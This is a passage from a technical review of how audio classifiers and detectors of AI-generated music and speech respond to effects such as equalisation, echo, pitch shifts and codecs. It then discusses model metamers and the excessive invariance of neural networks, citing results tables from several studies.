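Conversation may be harder than multiple choice when effects are applied, because the model has to understand a spoken request before it can answer and has no written choices to help. In *VCB Bench* (2025), acoustic echo was among the most damaging changes tested. GLM-4-Voice's score fell from over 80 to below 40, while Qwen3-Omni's fell much less.

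### Should an embedding keep timbre?

A singing detector should give the same answer before and after equalisation, but a program that suggests equaliser settings needs information about the recording's timbre. If both use the same encoder, its embeddings have to keep that information, because a head trained on them can't restore what the encoder has removed. The singing detector's head can learn to ignore the timbre information.

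Current encoders keep much of the acoustic information that effects change. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) reports that small trained networks could estimate reverberation time and spectral content from the embeddings of CLAP and eight other audio models. They could also estimate loudness, except from Wav2Vec2, WavLM-Large and MERT. Those three discard loudness by design, so a head built on any of them is unaffected by volume changes but can't judge loudness.

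Lee, Martínez-Ramírez and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Representation Learning for Audio Transformations*, trained networks to detect which types of effect had been applied to a recording, using only its embedding. For equalisers, the F1 score (out of 100) was 7.2 with CLAP and 0.3 with MERT, but 51.6 with an encoder that Lee and colleagues had trained for the purpose. General-purpose embeddings apparently do little to resolve the toy classifier's ambiguity about whether a dull recording comes from a dark instrument or a filtered bright one. A head that cannot tell the two apart will struggle to correct for the filter.

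Lee and colleagues also tested whether sounds processed with the same effect have similar embeddings. Given one processed recording, the model had to find another with the same effect among 20 candidates. When all 20 came from the same instrumental track, CLAP chose correctly 68.6% of the time. When the correct candidate was a different instrument and the 19 wrong ones had the same source as the given recording, it chose correctly only 1.0% of the time, well below the 5% expected by chance. CLAP's embeddings therefore respond to effects, but the distances between them depend much more on the source.

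*Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a system based on frozen MERT scored 95 out of 100 at identifying tracks with added reverberation. When Katsis and colleagues increased the reverberation, the same encoder's F1 score on witheFlow's emotion labels fell by 0.15. The datasets and settings differ, but the results are compatible, because an altered recording can remain closer to its original than to any other track and still cross the boundary between two emotions.

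Training the encoder itself to ignore a change can harm other tasks. *On the Effect of Data-Augmentation on Local Embedding Properties* (2024) describes music encoders trained to give similar embeddings to pitch-shifted versions of a song. Neighbouring embeddings were then less likely to come from music in the same key, which a pitch shift alters. Training an encoder to ignore equalisation could similarly harm tasks that depend on timbre.

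Lee and colleagues instead give each recording two embeddings, one for the processed sound and one for the processing. The embedding of the processing was better for finding the same effect on a different instrument (48.7% against 40.4%), while the embedding of the processed sound was better for detecting which effects were present. The separation was incomplete, since a classifier could still use the embedding of the processing to tell drums, bass, vocals and other instruments apart 89.4% of the time. Many effects act differently on different sounds. A compressor, for example, reacts to the sharp peaks of a drum but not to a steady voice, so an embedding of what the effect did also carries some information about the source.

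## Why do detectors of AI-generated audio withstand some effects and not others?

A detector of AI-generated audio labels a recording by its origin. No effect can change that origin, so the correct label stays the same however strong the effect is. Listening tests can't show whether an altered recording still contains enough information to identify its origin, because people often can't tell AI-generated recordings from others even when nothing has been altered. The useful cue may be a trace of the generator that people can't hear. Music detectors mostly withstand equalisation and reverberation, which leave one such trace at the same frequencies, but some fail almost completely when a pitch shift moves the trace.

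### The trace that a generator leaves

Many music generators first produce a compact description of the music, which a decoder network then expands into a waveform. The decoder works in several steps, each of which multiplies the number of values per second by a whole number k, called the stride. In a common design, a step inserts k - 1 zeros after each value and then smooths the result with a short learned filter.

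*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025) derives what the zeros do to the spectrum. Suppose that the values entering a step are all 1 and the stride is 4. Inserting the zeros gives

1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, …

A constant has all its energy at 0 Hz, but this row of regular clicks also has energy at multiples of the click rate. The same happens with any signal. Zeros add nothing to the sum that defines a spectrum, so the spectrum keeps its shape, which for a sampled signal repeats at intervals of the sampling rate, fₛ. The old sampling rate could represent frequencies only up to fₛ/2, while the new one reaches k·fₛ/2, so the repeats become part of the sound. Signals inside a network usually have a strong constant component, partly because many networks replace negative values with zero. This component is a peak at 0 Hz, and the step copies it to

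fₛ, 2fₛ, 3fₛ, …

up to k·fₛ/2. A stride of 8 therefore gives five peaks, including the one at 0 Hz.

The smoothing filter could remove the copies. In the example, averaging every four neighbouring values makes the signal constant again. But a filter with only a few values changes the spectrum gradually, so it usually only weakens the narrow peaks, and the next step copies them again. The generator MusicGen uses the decoder of Encodec, a neural codec with strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2. These multiply to 320, which gives 161 possible peaks. In the version of Encodec that outputs 48,000 samples per second, the peaks lie 150 Hz apart.

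The strides are part of the network's design, so the positions of the peaks should not depend on its training. The researchers checked this by training another codec, DAC, four times, on three music collections and with different random starting weights. The peaks appeared at the same frequencies every time, with slightly different heights. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) sent a single click through Encodec and found regular ripples in the output's spectrum, although a click's spectrum is flat.

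A very simple detector can use these peaks. It averages a track's spectrum over time, subtracts the lowest nearby level at each frequency so that only the peaks remain, and computes a weighted sum of the result between about 5 and 16 kHz. In several tests it was more than 99% accurate. However, it recognised only 39.8% of the tracks from a version of the music generator Udio that was not in its training data, perhaps because that version had a different design.

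### What effects do to the peaks

An equaliser raises or lowers a narrow peak in the spectrum and its surroundings by nearly the same number of decibels, so the peak's height above its surroundings hardly changes. A detector that measures this height should still work after ordinary equalisation.

Removing a whole band also removes the peaks in it. *The AI music arms race* (2025), which Sturm co-wrote, tested detectors on 30,000 tracks, two thirds of them AI-generated. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, 2026) report that resampling the audio to 22,050 samples per second was enough to change the label of many AI-generated tracks. They group this result with failures caused by shifted frequencies. But if the detector accounts for the new sampling rate, resampling acts as a low-pass filter, which removes everything above 11 kHz and leaves the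 remaining frequencies where they were.

An echo adds a delayed copy of the sound, which changes the height of the generator's spectral peaks but not their frequency. A delay of about 1 ms acts as an equaliser, so a peak and the frequencies close to it rise or fall together. A long delay can raise or lower a steady peak by several decibels, as it does an organ note, but changes the music around the peak little on average, so some peaks stand out more and others less. Reverberation adds many delayed copies, so it should also leave most of the pattern of peaks in place.

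A pitch shift moves the peaks. Dugelay and colleagues explain that the software usually stretches the recording in time, which affects the strength of the peaks but not their position, and then resamples it to the original duration, which multiplies every frequency by the same factor. For one semitone, the factor is about 1.059, so a peak at 8,000 Hz moves to 8,476 Hz, and peaks that were 150 Hz apart are now 159 Hz apart. If a detector has a fixed weight for each frequency, its weights no longer line up with the peaks.

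Speed changes, which also multiply every frequency, provide a direct test. Dugelay and colleagues trained their own version of the peak detector on unaltered music, including songs from the generator Suno. On Suno songs, its F1 score fell from 0.998 to 0.008 when they varied the playback speed between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal. The score was so low because the detector labelled nearly all the AI-generated songs as human-made. (They also designed a detector that withstands speed changes.)

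Codecs such as MP3 save space by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to hear, which can include faint peaks at high frequencies. They also add noise that can hide the remaining peaks. Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *RADAR Challenge 2026* that codecs may remove the high-frequency traces of synthetic speech.

### A detector that answers "real" by default

The first large tests came before this explanation of the peaks. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) passed each of 25,000 tracks of real music through nine versions of four decoders. Each reconstruction contained the same music as the original and was stored at the same bitrate, so a detector trained to tell them apart could not rely on genre, artist or file format and had to use whatever the decoder had changed. People can often tell a reconstruction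 from the original when they hear both, but find it much harder when they hear only one.

A small convolutional network that classified spectrograms of 0.8 seconds of audio was 99.8% accurate. It also labelled 99.9% of 2,500 MusicGen snippets correctly, although it had trained only on reconstructions. Afchar and colleagues then altered the test recordings with random equalisation and reverberation, pitch shifts of up to two semitones, changes of duration of up to 20%, and codecs at 64 kilobits per second. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with ranges where they tested several versions of a decoder.

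| Effect | Overall | Encodec | DAC | GriffinMel | Musika | Real music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 99.7–100 | 99.3–99.7 | 99.8–100 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Equalisation | 97.6 | 95.1–97.4 | 91.7–93.9 | 96.6–98.0 | 97.8 | 99.7 |
| Reverberation | 96.9 | 95.9–97.7 | 93.7–96.0 | 91.2–94.1 | 87.2 | 99.7 |
| Time stretch | 88.6 | 72.5–76.4 | 79.1–84.4 | 72.2–83.4 | 76.5 | 99.4 |
| Pitch shift | 66.6 | 1.1–1.2 | 1.7–3.1 | 97.5–99.3 | 96.4 | 99.4 |
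| MP3 | 73.8 | 7.0–57.0 | 44.3–69.7 | 41.3–92.4 | 49.4 | 99.3 |
| AAC | 58.4 | 0.8–12.7 | 2.9–7.5 | 26.7–56.9 | 40.7 | 99.7 |

Real music counts for half of the overall score, so a detector that labelled everything "real" would score 50%. This is how the detector could score 66.6% under pitch shift while failing almost completely on six of the nine decoder versions.

After pitch shifting, Afchar and colleagues' detector almost always labelled recordings "real", whether they were real or came from Encodec or DAC. If pitch shifting had merely confused the detector, it would also have mislabelled some real music. They infer that the network detects the traces of particular decoders and labels a recording "real" when it finds none. Another experiment supports this, because a network trained on one family of decoders usually recognised almost none of the reconstructions from another. They warn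 that the network's output is therefore not a percentage of AI content.

The steady results for real music are weak evidence of what the network has learned about it, because a program that labelled everything "real" would also be invariant to every effect.

Afchar and colleagues could not explain why the network withstood equalisation, reverberation and, to a lesser extent, time stretching. Unchanged peak positions would explain all three, and the differences between decoders fit this explanation. After a pitch shift, the outputs of Encodec and DAC, which have clear peaks, became almost undetectable, while those of GriffinMel and Musika, which build the sound from spectrograms, remained easy to detect. GriffinMel also leaves audible phase errors, which could survive a change of pitch. Another possible explanation is that the network was trained with random changes of volume. These add a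 constant to the whole log spectrogram, and a gentle equaliser does nearly the same within any small region of it. The experiment does not separate these explanations or establish that the network used the peaks at all.

Because the "synthetic" examples were human recordings that had passed through a decoder, the network learned to detect decoders. It would probably classify a human performance stored with Encodec as AI-generated.

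### Equalisation and pitch shifts across eleven detectors

MUSEBENCH shows how far these results apply to other detectors. Liu and colleagues collected music from ten generators, including Suno and Udio, and tested nine detectors they trained themselves and two commercial ones. Their equaliser raised or lowered the bass, middle or treble by 6 dB. Their pitch and time effect shifted each track by one or two semitones and changed its speed by 10%.

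The table shows the percentage of AI-generated tracks that each detector labelled as human-made. The last column shows the opposite error, the percentage of 8,672 unaltered human tracks labelled as AI-generated. Musicians uploaded these tracks to the Free Music Archive before 2010, and none were in the detectors' training data.

| Detector | AI missed, unaltered | AI missed, equalisation | AI missed, pitch and time | Older human music labelled AI |
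|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-SVM | 34.7 | 32.9 | 31.9 | 44.1 |
| Deezer | 2.8 | 6.4 | 93.6 | 5.6 |
| M5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| RawNet2 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 60.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.2 | 0.2 | 17.0 | 56.5 |
| ResNet18+Spec | 0.0 | 3.1 | 11.3 | 71.6 |
| AST | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 20.2 |
| ViT | 0.3 | 0.2 | 19.9 | 59.3 |
| SpecTTTra | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 60.3 |
| Ircam Amplify | 28.9 | 41.6 | 42.1 | not tested |
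| Resemble AI | 35.3 | 42.0 | 29.8 | not tested |

Equalisation raised the miss rate of the nine trained detectors by at most 3.6 percentage points. The Deezer detector, the one that uses spectral peaks, missed 6.4% of the equalised tracks but 93.6% of those with altered pitch and speed, as one would expect if it depends on the peaks' positions. The neural networks did much better after pitch and speed changes, so they must either use other traces or detect the same ones at new frequencies.

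The commercial detectors' results are harder to interpret. Ircam Amplify missed 41.6% of the equalised tracks, up from 28.9% of the unaltered ones, but it also missed 41.9% of tracks after loudness normalisation, which mainly turns the volume up or down. Because of the cost, Liu and colleagues gave the commercial detectors only 300 tracks per effect, compared with 4,500 unaltered AI tracks. Those 300 may have been harder to detect. Chance alone can also shift a miss rate by five or six percentage points in samples this small.

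A more serious problem is that Liu and colleagues applied the effects only to AI-generated tracks, so a detector that tends to label unfamiliar recordings as AI would look robust in this test. ResNet18+Spec made no mistakes on human music from the collections used for its training, but labelled 71.6% of the older human tracks as AI-generated (last column of the table), so it clearly doesn't label a track as real whenever it finds no familiar trace. RawNet2 missed few altered tracks but also mislabelled most of the older human music. AST has the best combination of results, although it still mislabelled a fifth of that music. Testing the detectors on equalised and pitch-shifted human music would show how much of their apparent robustness comes from a tendency to label unfamiliar recordings as AI.

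Liu and colleagues also removed one frequency band at a time to find out which bands each detector relied on. These differed between detectors trained on the same data. For instrumental music, AST relied partly on frequencies between 12 and 18 kHz, while the two detectors that receive the waveform directly were more sensitive to low frequencies. As in other filtering experiments, some of the errors may have occurred because the filtered sound was unfamiliar. A detector can depend on a band but tolerate a 6 dB change to it if it uses a pattern within the band rather than the band's overall level.

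### When human music has been edited

Musicians can lose income or reputation when a detector wrongly flags their work as AI-generated, so errors on edited human recordings matter too. Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, collected AI-made and edited versions of the same songs from YouTube. The edited versions included remixes and slowed recordings. They trained a detector to tell the two apart, and never split a song's versions between training and test data, so the detector could not succeed by recognising the song.

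The detector mislabelled 28% of the edited ten-second clips as AI-generated and missed 16% of the AI-generated ones. After combining the clips from each video, it reached a balanced accuracy of 81%, the average of its accuracy on the two groups. Moroşanu and colleagues conclude that editing can leave traces that resemble a generator's. The result is consistent with this, but they did not report how often the detector mislabelled the unedited originals, so the errors may have had another cause. The test was also small, with 97 videos of 15 songs, and YouTube's compression of the uploads may have weakened the generators' traces.

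### Synthetic speech through filters and echoes

Detectors of synthetic speech show less of a common pattern in which effects they withstand. In *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) tested ten detectors on speech from six vocoders, programs that turn a description of speech into a waveform. Five of the detectors used large pretrained audio models. On speech without added effects, nine of the ten were at least 98.7% accurate, and RawNet2 reached 94.2%.

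Low-pass filters particularly harmed two detectors that work on spectra, LFCC-LCNN and ResNet_Spec. They had less effect on detectors based on the speech models Wave2Vec2, HuBERT and Whisper, but strong high-pass filters made these detectors much less accurate. Three others, Wave2Vec2BERT, AASIST and RawGATST, withstood both kinds of filter. High-pass filters did more damage overall, which suggests that many detectors depend on the low frequencies these filters remove. Li and colleagues instead interpret the result as a sign that many detectors depend on high frequencies, although high-pass filters keep those.

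Li and colleagues also added echoes with delays of 0.1 to 0.9 seconds, too long to act as an equaliser. At every delay, the audio scored above 4 on ViSQOL, a program that estimates how listeners would rate sound quality from 1 to 5. Even the shortest delay lowered the accuracy of the Wave2Vec2 detector from 98.7% to 55.8%, the HuBERT detector from 99.3% to 82.3%, and the Whisper detector from 99.4% to 90%. RawNet2 gradually became less accurate as the delay increased, while most of the other detectors stayed accurate.

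These failures may differ from the one in Afchar's experiment, where the detector gave a default answer. Li and colleagues measured accuracy at the threshold where a detector mislabels equal shares of real and fake recordings. If they reset the threshold for each effect, an accuracy of 55.8% means that the detector's scores for real and fake speech overlapped almost completely, so labelling more recordings as fake would not have helped. Li and colleagues attribute the differences between detectors to whether they use patterns in time or in frequency, but did not test this separately.

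Pitch shifts and changes of duration were difficult for most of the speech detectors, and neural codecs were especially damaging. A neural codec can erase the traces of the original vocoder and add traces of its own decoder. It adds these decoder traces to real speech too, which could make real and generated speech harder to tell apart.

Speech played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded is filtered by the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) found that this raised the best detector's equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where it mislabels genuine and fake speech equally often) from 4.7% to 18.2%, while its accuracy on genuine speech barely changed. Retraining with measured room responses reduced the equal error rate on re-recorded speech to 11.0%.

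A detector can fail on telephone-filtered speech even when the filtered audio still contains enough information to tell real speech from synthetic. *Explainable-by-Design Audio Deepfake Detection via Wiener-Hopf Linear Prediction* (2026) describes a detector that analyses how well earlier samples of a recording predict later ones. It did much worse when a filter kept only 300 to 3,400 Hz, but after further training it had a very low error rate on one collection of telephone-filtered speech.

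The RADAR Challenge tested detectors under a wider mixture of conditions in 2026. Its final round had 102,726 recordings in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, with synthetic speech from ten systems. The organisers applied random combinations of effects, including reverberation, telephone filtering and codecs. The best entry had an equal error rate of 5.1% and the organisers' baseline had one of 42.6%; guessing would give 50%. Luong and colleagues, who report these results, do not break them down by effect. The baseline's training data dated from 2019, so unfamiliar languages and newer speech generators probably also caused some of its errors.

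## What do the failures show about the invariances networks learn?

A network that changes its answer when someone filters a recording lacks an invariance that people have. Networks are also invariant to some changes that people notice, so they can give the same answer to sounds that people hear as completely different. Tests with filters, echoes and rooms miss this second problem because they only use changes that don't affect the correct label. To find it, researchers construct sounds or images that a network cannot tell apart and ask people what they hear or see. Most of these experiments used images, but the best-known one also used speech.

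### Too sensitive and too invariant

The two-band toy classifier has both faults. It stops labelling a track hip hop when someone cuts the bass and raises the treble by 4 dB. It also gives steady noise at 57 dB in the low band and 47 dB in the high band the same score as the original track, +0.6, although the noise has no rhythm, voice or instruments. Equalising a test set would expose only the first fault.

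Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define the two faults by comparing a classifier D with an oracle o, such as a person, who gives the correct label. If someone changes an input x into x*, the classifier is too sensitive when

D(x*) ≠ D(x), but o(x*) = o(x)

and too invariant when

D(x*) = D(x), but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

The same error can count as too much sensitivity or too much invariance, depending on which recording it is compared with. If a network labels a recording of "sir" as "stir", it is too sensitive compared with another "sir" that it labels correctly, and too invariant compared with a real "stir". A filter test always starts from a correctly labelled recording and applies changes that people ignore, so it detects only errors of sensitivity.

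Sturm's experiment with random combinations of music loops was an early test for the other fault. Two genre classifiers labelled the combinations confidently, but people agreed with those labels no more often than chance.

Some invariance is unavoidable, because a classifier reduces a long recording to a few numbers. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, give a formula for how much. If the input has d numbers, then

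d - r

independent small changes leave the output the same. Here r is the rank of the Jacobian, the table of how strongly each output responds to each input, and it cannot exceed the number of outputs. Two seconds of sound at 20,000 samples per second contain 40,000 numbers. A network with 794 outputs must therefore ignore at least 39,206 independent small changes to that sound. Human hearing discards a lot too, so what matters is whether networks and people discard the same things.

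### How to make a model metamer

In the study of colour, metamers are lights with different spectra that look the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural sound or image does. They made each one as follows:

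1. Choose a layer of the network and record its activations, A, for a natural sound.
2. Feed the network white noise and record the activations, A′, at the same layer.
3. Adjust the noise slightly to reduce the mismatch |A - A′| / |A|, without changing the network, and repeat this 24,000 times.
4. Keep the result only if its activations match the original's better than those of randomly paired recordings match each other, and if the network gives it the same label as the original.
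5. Ask people to identify it.

In these networks, each layer receives only what earlier layers pass on, so two sounds that match at the chosen layer also match at every later one, including the final decision. They can still differ at earlier layers.

The fair test is whether people hear the same word in the metamer as in the original, even if they can tell the two apart. A network trained only to recognise words may reasonably ignore who is speaking, which a listener would notice at once.

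### What people heard

Feather and colleagues tested two speech networks, CochCNN9 and CochResNet50. Both begin with a fixed imitation of the ear's frequency analysis, followed by a convolutional network trained to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Twenty people listened online to clips or their metamers and typed the word they heard, choosing from 793 possibilities, so guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time. In earlier lab tests of the same task, people had identified 86% of natural clips, and the online listeners did about as well.

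People were much worse at recognising metamers from the late layers of both networks. These metamers sounded like noise, although the networks still classified them as the original word. Ten image networks showed the same pattern, and people identified metamers from their last layers barely better than chance. Metamers from early layers were usually easy to recognise, but mostly because they still closely resembled the original.

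The experimenters only matched the activations. They did not search for sounds that people would fail to recognise, whereas Gouyon and colleagues searched for filters that caused errors. The matching procedure may still favour some metamers over others, perhaps noisy ones because it starts from noise. That could exaggerate the difference between two networks, but it can't explain why people fail to recognise the metamers. If a network ignored only what people ignore, all its metamers would be recognisable, whatever procedure produced them.

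Someone had to construct these sounds, so the result doesn't mean that the networks often mistake everyday noise for words. A network can also pass the test without being any good. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that copied its input would pass perfectly, because its only metamer would be the original.

Hand-designed features also have metamers, and their designer knows in advance what the features ignore. In *Musical Metamerism with Time-Frequency Scattering*, Lostanlen and Han (2024) make musical metamers from features that measure how the spectrogram varies over time and across frequency. They propose using such metamers in experiments on what makes a song familiar. The features are averaged over a chosen duration T and pitch range F, so they barely change if the music shifts by less than T in time or F in pitch. However, they include the average level around each frequency,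 so an equaliser would change them even though transposing the music by less than F barely does.

Averaging sound over long stretches discards information that people need to recognise words. Feather and colleagues found that metamers matched only on time-averaged statistics of the sound were unrecognisable as words, even though people use such statistics for other purposes.

### Does resistance to attack make metamers recognisable?

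Feather and colleagues also trained speech networks on adversarial examples, altering either the waveform or the output of the simulated ear. Training on altered waveforms made the metamers of four of five speech networks significantly easier for people to recognise, and training on altered output from the simulated ear helped more. Training with random changes of the same size did not help in this way. After either kind of adversarial training, people still could not recognise many metamers from late layers.

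The improvement did not simply follow from greater resistance to attack. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, resistance and metamer recognition had a correlation of only 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Resistance to more visible changes did not predict recognition either. Feather and colleagues tested 26 image networks on two benchmarks of unusual images, including silhouettes, line drawings and filtered photographs. Performance on the benchmarks had correlations of -0.16 and -0.17 with metamer recognition, neither significant.

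Adversarial training may even make a network too invariant. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), image classifiers trained to withstand any change up to a fixed size were more likely than ordinary classifiers to miss small changes that altered the correct label. The size of a change is a poor measure of whether people notice it. In speech, filling the brief dip in level that distinguishes "stir" from "sir" changes the word but may add little energy. A network trained to ignore every change of that size would have to ignore this one.

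The two findings are compatible because the experiments tested different inputs. The metamers started as noise and could end up at any distance from the original image, while Jacobsen's attacks were small changes to the original, meant to alter what it showed. Training could remove many of the distant, noise-like metamers and still add harmful ones close to the original.

### Quirks of a single network

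If recognising words required a network to ignore certain differences, other networks trained on the same task should ignore them too. Feather and colleagues tested this by giving each network's metamers to the others. Like people, the other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard image network. Other auditory networks recognised metamers from the standard CochResNet50 somewhat better, perhaps because all the auditory networks share the same simulated ear. Across 144 layers of auditory networks, the metamers that people recognised best were mostly the ones that other networks recognised best too.

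Many of the unwanted invariances are therefore specific to one network rather than required by the task. Individual people might have such quirks too, but nobody can make metamers for a particular person's brain to check. Feather and colleagues respond that a recognition system does not need these quirks, since several changes to training and design reduced them in the networks.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, reasoned that an image matched to several networks at once should avoid the quirks of each. They adjusted each image for ten steps to match one network, then ten to match the next, and so on for 40,000 steps. About 25 networks not used to make the images then classified them. On average, these networks gave 41.9% of late-layer metamers the original label, compared with less than 20% in most earlier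 experiments.

Convolutional networks produced the most recognisable metamers. A group of adversarially trained transformers, which combine information from the whole image, produced metamers that looked natural but that other networks often mislabelled.

These results rest on recognition by networks, an imperfect substitute for recognition by people. Early-layer metamers should be easiest to recognise because they differ least from the original, yet the networks gave only 47.7% of them the original label, compared with 54.7% of middle-layer metamers. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that small traces of the generation process can mislead a network even when people still identify the image easily.

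Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, measured how far such invariances depend on a network's design. They used 80 image networks from 15 families of related designs to predict how two visual areas of the brain respond to photographs. They then made 9,000 metamers, each matched to the predictions of one family. An error of 0 means a metamer and its original give the same prediction, and an error of 1 is the average difference between two unrelated images. The average error was 0.09 in the family that produced the metamer and 0.41 in other families.

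The researchers had optimised for low error within the family, so a lower error there was inevitable. The error in other families shows that they share some, but not all, of the invariance. These metamers preserve predicted brain responses, so the errors do not measure whether people would recognise the images.

### Why training can leave useful information unused

Jacobsen and colleagues argue that cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, encourages excessive invariance. It penalises a network by -log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. If one cue already raises p to 0.99, the penalty is only about 0.01, and learning more cues can reduce it by no more than that. A genre classifier that has learned to recognise Bob Marley's voice, for instance, gains little on his songs from also learning reggae rhythms.

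One study tested this idea with an invertible network, which loses no information and can run backwards from its output to an image. The network turns an image into a list of numbers. The first part of the list, zₛ, determines the label, and the rest, zₙ, has no effect on it. The researchers took zₛ from one image and zₙ from another, and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same label probabilities as the first. This worked for handwritten digits and for the thousand classes of ImageNet. A gradient-based version of the method produced similar failures in a standard network, so invertibility was not the cause.

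The ignored numbers also contained the information needed to classify the images. A second classifier trained on zₙ alone was more accurate than the original.

The argument can be stated in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a label y and an image x, an invertible network satisfies

I(y; x) = I(y; zₛ) + I(y; zₙ | zₛ)

The first term on the right is the information zₛ carries about the label, and the second is the information zₙ would add. Suppose a single bright pixel at the edge of each training image identifies the digit. If the network encodes this pixel in zₛ, the first term is at its maximum, so the digit's shape adds no information about the label and can stay in zₙ. When the pixel is removed, zₛ carries much less information about the label, although the shape is still in the image.

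Jacobsen and colleagues built this dataset and another in which each digit had its own type of background texture. For testing, they removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random. They also tried a revised objective that penalises the network if a second classifier can predict the label from zₙ. The table gives error rates in per cent. Random guessing would give 90, and all the networks were below 0.6 when the planted cues were present.

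| Network and objective | Pixel removed | Textures at random |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, cross-entropy | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1 | 73.7 |
| Invertible network, revised objective | 34.7 | 60.0 |

The revised objective helped, which supports the explanation, but error rates remained high. The planted cues were also perfectly reliable in training. Real cues, such as an artist's voice or an album's equalisation, are less reliable, so a network has more to gain from learning other cues as well.

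Even when training explicitly rewards some invariances, a network can evidently still acquire others that people do not share. In self-supervised training, a network learns without labels to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same image. Feather and colleagues tested four such networks, and people could not recognise metamers from the networks' late layers.

A network's architecture can also create unwanted invariances. Many image networks keep only some of the values in a layer without first smoothing them, which can make fine detail indistinguishable from coarse patterns. Smoothing first made metamers from the middle layers much easier for people to recognise, but hardly helped with those from the final layers.

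### Does an invariance learned for some classes carry over to others?

Variation in the training data is another source of invariance. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) examines how well networks trained on one set of objects perform on another. The researchers used artificial images so that they could control changes of position, size, colour and other properties. Performance depended strongly on whether the training images varied in the ways the new task required, which mattered more than the number of training images, the architecture, or how the old and new objects were related.

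Some classes in a dataset may vary much more than others. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network that sees many rotated examples of one character learns to ignore the rotation of others. They used 49 kinds of handwritten Japanese characters, with 4,828 training images of the most common and only five of the rarest. They rotated every image by a random angle in one version of the dataset, varied the background brightness in another, and varied the stroke thickness in a third.

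They measured invariance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a network's label probabilities for an original image, P, and for a transformed one, Q:

D(P, Q) = Σ P(label) · log[P(label) / Q(label)]

Identical probabilities give a divergence of 0. If a network gives two labels probabilities of 90% and 10% before rotation and 60% and 40% after it, the divergence is 0.23, although the most probable label has not changed. The measure can therefore detect a partial loss of invariance that accuracy would miss.

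For all three transformations, the networks were less invariant on rarer characters. Showing the rare images more often helped only somewhat, because repetition adds no new angles or backgrounds. The pattern also appeared when every class had the same number of original images and the common classes differed only in having more transformed versions of them. Most of the difference therefore came from the variety of transformations rather than the number of different originals.

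If audio networks behave similarly, a classifier could still recognise equalised recordings of genres recorded in many studios but fail on those of a genre recorded in only a few. An average over all genres would hide this difference, so tests of filtering should report results for each class separately.

### Does it hold outside the range seen in training?

In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) trained three kinds of network on handwritten digits rotated to eight evenly spaced angles. They left out one combination of digit and angle, such as the upright 5, but included that digit at the other seven angles and every other digit at all eight. The networks did well on new images of the combinations they had seen, but much worse on the missing one. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but using more angles did.

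Perin and Deny's explanation relies on a mathematical approximation for very wide networks, in which training amounts to predicting labels from similarity to the training examples. With eight angles, the 5s closest to the missing upright 5 are tilted by 45 degrees, and an upright 3 may resemble it more than those tilted 5s do. With 60 angles, the closest 5s are tilted by only 6 degrees, so the network can label the missing image correctly from its similarity to them, without having learned anything general about rotation. Perin and Deny conclude that standard networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that is not already built into their architecture.

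The test is harder than it looks because no upright digit in the training data was a 5, so the angle was evidence against the correct answer. A learner with no reason to assume that angle and digit are unrelated could reasonably use that evidence. Zhou's experiment avoids this problem because its rotations were random for every class. Invariance still depended on how many examples the class had.

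Other theoretical work is more favourable when the training data contain every transformation of every example. According to Perin and Deny, two studies from 2024 prove that the combined output of many networks trained this way transforms correctly even for inputs unlike the training data, though the output of a single network may not. They also cite a 2025 study in which people recognised objects in unusual poses better than the best image networks and most vision-language models.

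If the similarity explanation is right, a network trained with bass cuts of 3 and 6 dB should cope with a cut of 5 dB but may fail at 20 dB. The explanation would also account for Qin and Lerch's warning against shifting training music only by whole semitones, since a semitone may be too large a step.

### What a changed label implies

If a filter changes the label a classifier gives to even one recording, the classifier is not invariant to that filter. The changed label does not show which cue the classifier used, because a filter alters many properties of a recording at once.

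A wrong label also does not show that the embedding lost the category. Suppose a singing detector's embedding is (1, 0) for recordings with singing and (-1, 0) for the others, and the classifier outputs "singing" when the first number is positive. A filter adds 3 to both numbers, which gives (4, 3) and (2, 3), so the classifier now labels every recording as singing. But the first number minus the second is still 1 for singing and -1 for the rest, so a classifier that used this difference would be invariant to the filter even though the embedding is not.

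Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain may represent a word and the speaker's voice separately instead of discarding the voice. This might explain why people do not share the networks' invariances, but the metamer experiments do not test this idea.

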